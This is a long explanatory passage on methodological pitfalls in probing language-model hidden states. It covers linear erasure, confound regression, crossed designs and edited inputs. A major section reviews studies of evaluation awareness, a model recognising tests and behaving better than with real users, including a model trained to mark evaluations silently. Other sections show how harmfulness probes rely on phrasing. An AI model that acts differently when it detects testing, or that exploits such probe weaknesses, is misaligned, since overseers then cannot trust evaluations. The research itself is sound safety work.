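| Truth signal in $h_1$ alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |

These figures assume that the researcher knows the coefficients exactly. In practice, 2,000 statements with 95% agreement include only 100 exceptions, and the standard error of $c_j$ is 2.3 times what it would be if source and truth were unrelated. Small errors across the thousands of coordinates in a real hidden state can add up to a trace of the source that a probe can use. Joint regression also assumes that the source shifts the hidden state by the same amount for true and false statements. The new probe's accuracy on held-out exceptions is a useful check, because a probe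 that relied on the source would get them wrong.

### Linear erasure

Residualisation is one of several methods of linear erasure, which makes a property unreadable to linear probes. *LEACE* shows that equal class averages are necessary as well as sufficient for linear erasure. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate has zero covariance with the class. Residualising on the source meets this condition because least-squares residuals have zero covariance with the regression's predictors.

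INLP, the method used in amnesic probing, removes one probe's direction after another, while LEACE needs only one calculation. LEACE rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions along which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Among all linear transformations (plus a constant shift) that achieve erasure, this one changes the hidden states least on average. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction. Once fitted, INLP and LEACE can process a text of unknown source, while residualisation requires the source of every text.

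Neither LEACE nor INLP avoids perfect confounding, because erasing the source means equalising the averages of the sources, which are also the averages of the labels. In the two-coordinate example with perfect confounding, LEACE does the same as mean projection and leaves only noise. With 95% agreement, it leaves only the combination $3h_1 - 0.9h_2$, which gives an accuracy of 56.0%, almost the same as residualisation. INLP can do even worse, since Kumar and colleagues show that its first projection may damage the task's own features and leave the unwanted concept in place.

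A newer method called SPLINCE is designed to protect the task. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it meets the same condition for erasure while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label. If source and label are the same variable, the same covariance would have to be both zero and unchanged. Even with 95% agreement, SPLINCE would not help a probe retrained on the two-coordinate example, because $3h_1 - 0.9h_2$ is the only combination that has no covariance with the source. Joint regression does better because it removes only the source's own contribution and leaves the truth signal in place, even though that signal carries some information about the source.

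*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, shows a similar problem in real data. The researchers trained a network to classify tweets as happy or sad, then removed information about whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. Both dialects and both sentiments were equally common overall, but the researchers varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English and gave sad tweets the opposite split between dialects.

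| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Before erasure, accuracy rises with the imbalance because dialect increasingly predicts the label. Some of the drop after erasure is therefore intended. But a classifier that ignored dialect and kept all the information about sentiment should score about 75% in every row. The last two rows are eight or nine points lower, so erasure probably removed some information about sentiment too. This may be because the network had learned from the unbalanced tweets and mixed dialect and sentiment in its features.

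This happened even though Ravfogel and colleagues trained the dialect probe in each round on tweets of a single sentiment, so that it couldn't use sentiment as a stand-in for dialect. Like joint regression, this method needs some tweets that don't follow the correlation between sentiment and dialect. If every happy tweet were in one dialect, the happy tweets would contain only one class, so the dialect probe would have nothing to learn from them.

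Linear erasure also leaves some information behind. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender associations from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying them fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. If a researcher residualises on the source and then trains a nonlinear probe, the probe may therefore still detect the source.

Even some linear scores can remain informative, because the guarantee concerns average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when both classes have the same average score. Suppose nine true statements score 1, a tenth scores −9, and all false statements score 0. Both averages are 0, yet a true statement outranks a false one 90% of the time. Logistic regression would give this score no weight, but a direction found another way could still rank the statements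 well.

### Biases in confound regression

Neuroscientists met these problems earlier. In a decoding analysis, they train a classifier on brain scans, much as a probing study trains one on hidden states. They often remove nuisance variables by residualisation, which they call confound regression. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested confound regression on scans of 217 people. The classifier used local brain structure to predict whether a person was a man or a woman, and the confound was overall brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6.

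When the researchers fitted the regression once on all the scans and then cross-validated the classifier, it performed significantly below chance in many of the analyses. They traced this to the order of the two steps. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound that matched the label perfectly, the classifier got every test example wrong.

Suppose, for example, the researcher residualises all 2,000 statements in the two-source dataset together. The residuals of the 1,000 true statements then sum to zero on every coordinate. She trains a probe on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. If the training statements happen to average 0.01 on some coordinate, the test statements must average −0.04. Every accidental difference between true and false in the training set therefore reverses in the test set, and a probe with thousands of coordinates can combine many such differences.

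The remedy is to fit the regression inside each cross-validation fold, on the training examples only, and apply the same coefficients to the test examples. When Snoek and colleagues did this, accuracy on the simulated noise was at chance. On the brain scans, accuracy was lower than without correction but still significantly above chance. Later studies have used the same procedure, including *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, which also standardises the confounds using training data alone.

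Sahoo and colleagues do not say whether they fitted their regression inside the folds. Their residual accuracy of 33.5% shows no obvious sign of the bias, which would have pushed it below a third. Even fitting the regression correctly would not have made the inference valid, because it prevents scores below chance but cannot restore a signal that the regression has removed.

This kind of error can hide a real effect. Todd and colleagues (2013) decoded from brain activity which of two rules a person was following. After they regressed out reaction time, decoding was no longer above chance in a substantial part of the brain, which suggested that the classifier had only detected how hard people were working. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) accounted for reaction time at an earlier stage of the analysis and found widespread significant decoding. Snoek and colleagues suggest that Todd and colleagues'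 null result may have come from fitting the regression on the whole dataset.

Discarding examples until confound and label no longer correlate introduces its own bias. In the scans of grey matter, this meant dropping 100 of the 217 people, yet performance often went up. Snoek and colleagues found that the discarded people tended to be the hardest to classify. In a simulated dataset chosen to make the effect visible, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 80.1%, and the classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong. A researcher who drops texts until true and false statements have similar lengths could inflate her probe's score in the same way. The risk is probably smaller when the confound is a category, such as the source, because she can choose at random which texts to drop from each combination of source and label. But if two of the combinations are empty, she would have to delete the whole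 dataset to balance it.

Balanced data can also produce misleading scores if the split leaves the training set unbalanced. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) describes brain scans in which half the runs presented condition A before condition B and the other half did the reverse, so trial order was balanced overall. But holding out one A-first run left mostly B-first runs for training. The classifier therefore learned an order effect that was wrong for the test run, and accuracy was significantly below chance. Training on two runs of each order removed the bias.

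### Why perfect confounding cannot be undone by analysis

A better regression or a gentler form of erasure will not solve the problem that Sahoo and colleagues faced. Suppose one language model represents both truth and source, as in the example so far. A second model differs only in its first coordinate, which is $h_1 = s + e_1$ instead of $h_1 = z + e_1$, so it represents source twice and does not represent truth.

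If $s = z$ for every statement in the dataset, the two models produce the same numbers. Any analysis of those numbers gives the same result for both models, whether it uses a linear probe, a neural network or residualisation, even with a million more statements from the same two sources. But the models differ in what the researcher cares about. On a dataset where source and truth are unrelated, a probe could identify truth with 84.1% accuracy in the first model and only 50% in the second.

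She could choose between them by assumption, for instance by deciding that no language model would represent truth in its first coordinate, but the hidden states would provide no evidence for her choice. To learn the answer from data, she needs statements that break the match between source and truth, such as false statements from the source that supplied the true ones. In principle, a few are enough for joint regression, and a crossed design, with true and false statements from both sources, provides many. Sahoo and colleagues call for similar controls in reasoning benchmarks, so that deductive, inductive and abductive questions have the same layout, number of options and vocabulary.

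## Crossing the label with the format

In a crossed design, the researcher's dataset has four cells: true and false statements from the encyclopedia, and true and false statements from the quiz site. To find out what her original probe relies on, she can train it only on the two cells she started with, true encyclopedia statements and false quiz statements, and test it on the other two. The test cells reverse the pairing of truth and source, so a probe that relies on truth and a probe that relies on source will give opposite answers on them.

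The two-coordinate example produces both patterns. The table gives the share of statements that each probe labels true.

| Cell | Used for | Probe that uses only $h_1$ (truth) | Probe trained on the two original cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, encyclopedia | training | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| False, quiz | training | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| False, encyclopedia | test | 15.9% | 99.4% |
| True, quiz | test | 84.1% | 0.6% |

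She needs both test cells. Suppose a probe labels almost nothing true in either of them. Its results on false encyclopedia statements would suggest that it reads truth, and its results on true quiz statements would suggest that it reads the source. A misplaced threshold could cause both. It helps to average over the cells. If $p$ is the share labelled true, with subscripts for true or false (T, F) and encyclopedia or quiz (E, Q), then

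$$\text{effect of truth} = \frac{p_{TE} + p_{TQ}}{2} - \frac{p_{FE} + p_{FQ}}{2}$$

$$\text{effect of source} = \frac{p_{TE} + p_{FE}}{2} - \frac{p_{TQ} + p_{FQ}}{2}$$

For the trained probe, the effect of truth is 0.5 percentage points and the effect of source is 99.3. For the probe that uses only $h_1$, the effect of truth is 68.2 points and the effect of source is 0.

The hidden states may encode truth even when source has a large effect. A large effect of truth rules out source as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out other artefacts. If the true statements from both sources happen to be longer, the probe could still be detecting length.

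### Probes for evaluation awareness

The crossed design is central to a dispute about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it than with real users. Asking the model whether it is being tested may itself reveal that it is, so researchers have looked for the answer in its hidden states.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from 203 yes-or-no questions asking the model whether it is being tested. They paired each question with both answers, stored the hidden state at the answer, and subtracted the average for one answer from the average for the other. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.816 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) labeled "testing"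 or "deployment". Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not spurious correlations.

Those baselines rule out very little. Tests differ from user requests in more than length and special characters, and a direction that detected the layout of a multiple-choice question would also beat a random one. Nguyen and colleagues checked the probe on further datasets, but these have the same weakness, because the evaluation prompts came from benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the deployment prompts came from collections of user requests and instructions. They noticed that the probe tended to classify requests as tests when the requests resembled benchmark maths problems.

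### Filling the four cells

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova crossed the context of a prompt (evaluation or deployment) with its format (benchmark or free-form).

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First turns of MuTual dialogues | First turns of ShareGPT conversations |

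MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice benchmarks, ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues. Devbunova ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state of the last token. The "standard" probe learned from only two cells, benchmark questions and free-form user requests, while the "paired" probe learned from all four.

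The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median user request 113, so a probe could have separated them partly by length. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each class. This procedure, called histogram matching, aligns the whole distribution of lengths. Matching only the averages could leave one class with all the very short and very long prompts. The matched requests are longer than typical user requests, so the results apply less directly to short ones.

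Histogram matching covered only the two cells used to train the standard probe. The rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual turns are shorter. Length is therefore a poor explanation for the standard probe's results, but the paired probe could have relied on it to some extent.

Devbunova used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to fill the cell for deployment prompts in benchmark format. DeepSeek-V3 sorted the user requests by the kind of reasoning they needed, discarded those that suited none of the three benchmarks, and rewrote the rest as multiple-choice questions or maths word problems. Devbunova told it not to supply answers, but some rewrites contained them anyway, for example in a completed "Answer:" field.

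The standard probe labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" before Devbunova removed these leaked answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The answers had probably made the rewrites look less like real benchmark questions, which leave the answer open. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token, which an answer at the end of the prompt would affect. Without the clean-up, the probe would have appeared to identify 30% to 45% of the rewrites as user requests, when many of them got that label only because of DeepSeek-V3's mistake.

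### What the two probes detected

The layer 24 results are typical of the layers Devbunova reports. The table shows the share of prompts each probe labelled "evaluation".

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

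The standard probe follows the format almost perfectly. The effect of format is 96.7 percentage points, and the effect of context is 2.2. Formal language and authorship by a language model are unlikely to explain this result, because neither was enough to trigger the probe. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation".

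The effects are reversed for the paired probe, with 95.7 points for context and 2.9 for format. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. She claims that the usual training data can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

The negative result is convincing for a probe trained on benchmarks and chat. It doesn't necessarily apply to the probe that Nguyen and colleagues preferred, because that probe was trained on pairs containing the same question with different answers. In their study, format and label are confounded in the test data.

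### Is the paired probe reading the source?

The evidence for the paired probe is much weaker. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, while the evaluation cells come from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual. Rewriting a request as a multiple-choice question changes its layout but keeps much of its subject matter. A probe that distinguished the topics of ShareGPT conversations from those of the other four datasets would therefore produce the same pattern as one that recognised tests.

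A linear probe may be able to fit the labels without a feature that the two deployment cells share. If the average hidden states of the four cells do not lie in a single plane, a linear function can assign them any four values. This is almost certainly the case with thousands of coordinates and four such different kinds of text. The probe can therefore learn the required label for each cell separately, provided that the prompts cluster tightly enough around their averages.

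A control experiment could put benchmark questions and free-form user requests in one class, and MuTual turns and rewritten requests in the other, so that the classes correspond to neither context nor format. If a probe still reached about 98% accuracy on these classes, the paired probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that it had learned a concept. Devbunova does not report such a control.

The test data could not reveal this problem, because Devbunova split prompts from the same four cells into training (80%) and test (20%) sets. If the split was random, many requests also appeared in one format in training and in the other format in the test, labeled "deployment" both times.

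The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious. The full benchmark pairs each dialogue with a reasoning task, but Devbunova kept only the first turn and describes this as an approximation. The opening line of a conversation, such as a question about someone's weekend, gives a model little reason to think it is being tested. If the paired probe still labels every such line "evaluation", it is probably recognising MuTual.

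Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which neither probe had seen in training. These are free-form evaluation prompts, the same combination as the MuTual cell. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". We would expect this if the paired probe had learned to recognise particular datasets. Alternatively, the threshold may be wrong for harmful requests, which we can't check using a test set with only one class, or the model may not recognise these prompts as tests.

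To tell whether the probe detects context or source, the researcher would have to hold out whole datasets in every cell. She could train the paired probe as before and test it on questions from a different benchmark, free-form prompts from a different test, user requests from another collection, and rewrites of those requests. She would then calculate AUROC separately for benchmark-format and free-form prompts. A probe that detects context should stay well above 0.5 in both formats. There is no reason to expect this of a probe that detects the source, which could even rank the new prompts in reverse.

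### A partial test with new training data

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* by changing the training data instead. They built probes from contrasting pairs of prompts, using Nguyen and colleagues' method, and tested them on Devbunova's dataset. None of the four cells was in the training data, so the probes could not have learned to recognise them.

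Nayan and colleagues picked the best of each model's 25 to 47 layers using the test results. For ten versions of Gemma, the AUROC at that layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, which suggests a modest signal that does not depend on format. Averaged over all layers, AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.51 across the ten models, so probes at many layers must have ranked the prompts in reverse. The best layer also changed between datasets. For the 12-billion-parameter base model, it was layer 46 on SAD and layer 2 on the crossed dataset. A real signal might be stronger at some layers than at others, but a researcher would have to choose the layer on different data to show that this one is real.

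Nayan and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that the representation of evaluation does not depend on format. They trained a logistic regression on SAD prompts and tested it on held-out prompts that they had altered. Its AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, although the alterations reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. However, each alteration added the same block of text to every prompt, such as a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. This left the original wording intact, so the probe could still use every difference between the two classes.

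They also asked models directly whether each prompt in the crossed dataset was a test. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622, and several models that did well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed. It correctly labeled more than 90% of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also labeled almost all of the user requests rewritten in benchmark format as tests.

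### Format as a reason to suspect a test

The model's answers make the standard probe's results harder to interpret. Devbunova counts 94.5% of the rewritten requests as false positives because they came from users. But a multiple-choice question with four options looks like a test, and a model distinguishing tests from user requests could reasonably use that clue. A probe that perfectly detected how the model classifies each request might therefore produce the same false positives.

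*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for suspecting a test, which include the task's formatting and recall of a known benchmark. Format is therefore an artefact if the task label records where a prompt came from, but it may be a cause of what the label records if that is whether the model believes it is being tested.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label belief prompt by prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified the model as one that follows this rule, the sign appeared as follows:

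| Dataset | Type of prompt | Answers with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 99.7% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 5.0% |
| IFEval | Instructions to follow | 2.8% |
| WildChat | Real user requests | 14.8% |

If the sign records recognition accurately, labelling prompts by their source mislabels nearly all of HarmBench and IFEval. An accurate sign would also explain why Devbunova's probes labelled no HarmBench prompts "evaluation". The sign appeared on 94.3% of HarmBench prompts when the system prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation, so it doesn't depend on format alone.

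Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes built on the original Qwen model, and none reliably predicted the sign. Predicting the sign is a harder test than separating benchmarks from chat, and arguably a more relevant one. But the sign is also only a proxy. For part of the training, the researchers kept only evaluation prompts that had produced the sign and user requests that had not, which may have strengthened the sign's association with typical test questions.

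### Crossing the framing around identical text

Another way to remove the source is to put the same text in every cell and change only the words around it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present the same task text as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, he subtracted the average hidden state under the deployment framing from the average under the evaluation framing.

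If all 36 directions captured a model's sense of being tested, they should have been similar. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. The wording of the framing therefore strongly influenced what the probe measured.

This matters for claims about model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models and reported that evaluation awareness rises with size according to a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, which covers 11 models, found no general law, and in some model families awareness fell as size increased. Noël produced both trends in four Qwen2.5 models by changing the framings.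 With the evaluation framing fixed, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 depending on the deployment framing. Correlations across four models are unstable, but each framing's trend was largely the same when he recalculated it on separate halves of the test prompts. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variance in scores.

The scores in this debate measure how far AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. A probe that ranks every user request as more test-like than every test therefore counts as perfect evidence of evaluation awareness.

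Noël crossed the framings in training but, like the earlier studies, tested the directions on SAD. Its evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its deployment prompts are real user requests. He found that surface form alone largely separates the two, and that a direction with no information about evaluation recovered a substantial part of each published score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* has a similar problem. Training on carefully matched pairs gave an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but the test compared WildChat requests with questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Controlling the training data does not help much if the test again takes each label from a different source.

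A preliminary study on LessWrong, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, presents each question in all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment) and format. Only a short phrase indicates the context. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction from layer 24 had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with the same phrases. With new phrases, the AUROC fell to 0.635, no better than the study's controls, which included random directions and prompt length. At layers 8 and 12, the AUROC with new phrases was about 0.90.

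This result is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect an evaluation framing independently of both format and source, although it comes from one model and a single independent study. Crossing label with format did not remove every artefact, since the layer 24 direction had learned the particular phrases. Because those phrases present the prompt as a test or as real use, the result provides little evidence about whether a model can infer that it is being tested when the prompt does not tell it.

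## Editing inputs to change one thing at a time

When researchers can't find texts for every cell of a crossed design, they can often make the missing ones by editing the texts they have. The researcher with the encyclopedia and the quiz site could make two altered copies of a true encyclopedia statement. In one, she makes the statement false, perhaps by replacing "Paris" with "Berlin", and keeps the rest of the wording. In the other, she keeps the statement true and rewords it in the style of the quiz site. She then compares how far each edit moves the probe's score.

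In the two-coordinate example with perfect confounding, the probe's score is $h_1 + 3h_2$, which averages 10 for a true encyclopedia statement. Making the statement false changes $z$ from 1 to −1 and lowers the score by 2. Rewording it changes $s$ from 1 to −1 and lowers the score by 18. If the probe used only $h_1$, making the statement false would still lower the score by 2, but rewording it would have no effect on the score.

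Comparing a text with an edited copy avoids the differences in topic or difficulty that can exist between unrelated texts. This works only if the edit changes nothing except the property being studied, which is hard to guarantee.

### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) suspected that probes for grammatical structure were partly using meaning. In a sentence about a dog, a ball and chasing, for example, the meanings of the words already suggest which ones belong together. So in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, they changed the words in sentences but kept the grammar.

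In "Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?", Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for normal sentences. They then took test sentences from a standard corpus of parsed English and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type, creating what they called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. Each sentence kept its parse tree, so a probe that detected only syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

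One probe predicts which words the parse tree links directly. On the nonsense sentences, the share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used context-free word vectors.

The other probe estimates how many steps apart two words are in the tree, and its score is a rank correlation with the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that guesses the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

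Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the problem may lie in the probes. The probes were trained on normal sentences, so they may have learned to rely on meaning. Training them on nonsense sentences as well would have been fairer, but there weren't enough invented words to do this. Invented words are also unfamiliar to the language models, which may therefore represent the structure of nonsense sentences less well than usual.

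### Inserted words

Another kind of edit adds an artefact unrelated to the property being probed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) used this kind of edit in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* to test methods for finding truth in hidden states without labels.

These methods start from contrast pairs. For a film review, the researcher makes one text that ends by calling the review positive ($x^+$) and one that ends by calling it negative ($x^-$). A leading method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe $p$ to minimise

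$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

summed over all pairs. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both claims a probability of one half. The inventors of CCS hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature can give zero loss. Let $h$ be 1 if a review has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for whether the review mentions a dog can therefore achieve the same loss as a probe for truth.

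One experiment added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then applied unsupervised methods to hidden states from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The methods classified reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods, instead identified the inserted word with high accuracy. CCS identified it perfectly from many, but not all, of its random starting points.

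In a more realistic version, each prompt said that "Alice" thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word in the sentence about Alice, rather than representing an opinion.

Logistic regression trained on the correct labels worked well in all these experiments, as expected, because the inserted words were random and could not help it predict the labels. To test a supervised probe in this way, a researcher would have to make the inserted word agree with the label in the training data and then insert it at random in the test data.

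### Editing harmful requests

Wang and colleagues combined both kinds of edit, removing the harmful content from requests and then changing their wording. Their probes had the same weakness as the researcher's, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. The seven harmful datasets included AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTailsEval. The harmless ones were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions, and two sets of factual questions.

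On held-out prompts from the training datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Probes on the first layer were already 94.2% to 97.9% accurate, so the model's later layers added little. Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often each word or short phrase occurs in each class and choose the class that best fits a prompt's words. The naive Bayes classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most were above 95%.

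The probes did much worse on other datasets. A probe trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a misplaced threshold could account for part of the drop.

To find out what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and word count the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then asked GPT-4o to reword the edited prompts to remove the original dataset's phrasing while keeping the harmless meaning.

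The edited prompts are harmless, so the accuracy that the paper reports on them is the share that the probe classified as harmless. For the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, accuracy was 20.6%, so the probe still flagged 79.4% as harmful. After rewording, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The table gives this model's results as the share of prompts flagged as harmful.

| Version of the harmful prompts | Still harmful? | AdvBench | HarmBench |
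|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Dangerous words replaced | No | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Dangerous words replaced, then reworded | No | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Reworded only | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

Removing the harm from AdvBench prompts lowered the share flagged by about 20 percentage points, and rewording the harmless versions lowered it by another 75. Results were similar for the other two models. Across all three models and four harmful datasets, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions before rewording. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learned "instructional patterns", meaning the way each dataset phrases its requests.

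The last row of the table, with reworded requests for bombs, tests whether rewording makes the probe call any prompt harmless. If the probe also missed these requests, phrasing would explain nearly all of its predictions. If it still flagged them, it would have to be using the harmful content as well, perhaps by flagging any prompt with suspicious content or suspicious phrasing.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. MaliciousInstruct, one of the four datasets, has only 100 prompts, so accuracy on a 20% test split could change only in steps of five points. But Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 11% and 17% on its edited version. The edited sets therefore seem to include altered copies of prompts that the probe had seen in training with the label "harmful". The probe might have flagged "How to make a bread" because it closely resembled a particular training example. Rewording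 would remove that resemblance too, so the rise to 96.0% doesn't show whether the probe had learned a general pattern or individual prompts.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. This suggests that alarming words matter as well as phrasing, but the test doesn't separate the two, because many XSTest prompts are short how-to questions and many harmful prompts begin the same way. Testing equally short how-to questions without alarming words would show how many the probes flag for their form alone.

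### What the edits show about the model

The experiments give good reason to distrust probes trained on pairs of datasets like these, but they don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. The evidence would be stronger if they had also asked the models about the edited prompts, because word counts can separate the original datasets too.

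They also make a stronger claim, that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their evidence is that three types of classifier, including a small neural network, were all only 23% to 30% accurate on edited prompts. But all three learned from the same confounded data, so this result is weak evidence about probes trained on better data.

They also plotted the hidden states along their main directions of variation and found that harmful prompts and their edited versions clustered together. They infer that structure influences the hidden states more than meaning does. This may be right, but a direction for harm could also be missing from such a plot because it accounts for too little of the variance, as was the case for the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

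Researchers still use the design, though some now state its limits. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a probe trained on 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 Alpaca instructions, and acknowledges that the probe may exploit differences in source, topic or phrasing. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite Wang and colleagues' results and do not claim that their own probes detect harmfulness itself.

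### Training on matched requests

If the training data is the problem, a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests with similar wording should do better. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* with all of XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts. For example, the counterpart of the question about killing a Python process is a question about how to kill a person.

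Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He divided the prompts into eight groups by the kind of wording they shared and held out one group at a time, so that a probe could not classify the held-out prompts using alarming words from its labeled training prompts.

| Test | Probes | Best text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, held-out groups | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.728 |
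| OR-Bench | 0.669 to 0.840 | 0.640 |

The figures are AUROCs. On XSTest, the probes beat the best text classifier in every group for every model, so they must have used something that simple text features don't capture. The size of the lead is less certain because the text classifier was trained on only about 400 prompts, and each test group contained alarming words it hadn't seen. The language model already represented words such as "kill" and "murder" as related.

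OR-Bench contains toxic requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, written by other people using a different procedure. With one model, the probe's lead shrank to 0.03. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding ones, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. This fits Wang and colleagues' result, but the effect is much less extreme than a probe flagging four out of five edited prompts.

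Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a far larger matched dataset. They took harmful requests from 31 public sources and had the language model Claude write a natural version of each, plus a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label are called a minimal pair. The dataset has 522,671 pairs, and the two requests in a pair typically differ in seven words.

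They also made minimal pairs for truth, which avoid the problem of the encyclopedia and the quiz site. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the army with the Marine Corps. Every false answer is the correct answer for someone else, so the probe can't identify a false statement from the words "Marine Corps" alone. Whole types of fact, such as military service or birthplace, appear in either the training set or the test set, but not both.

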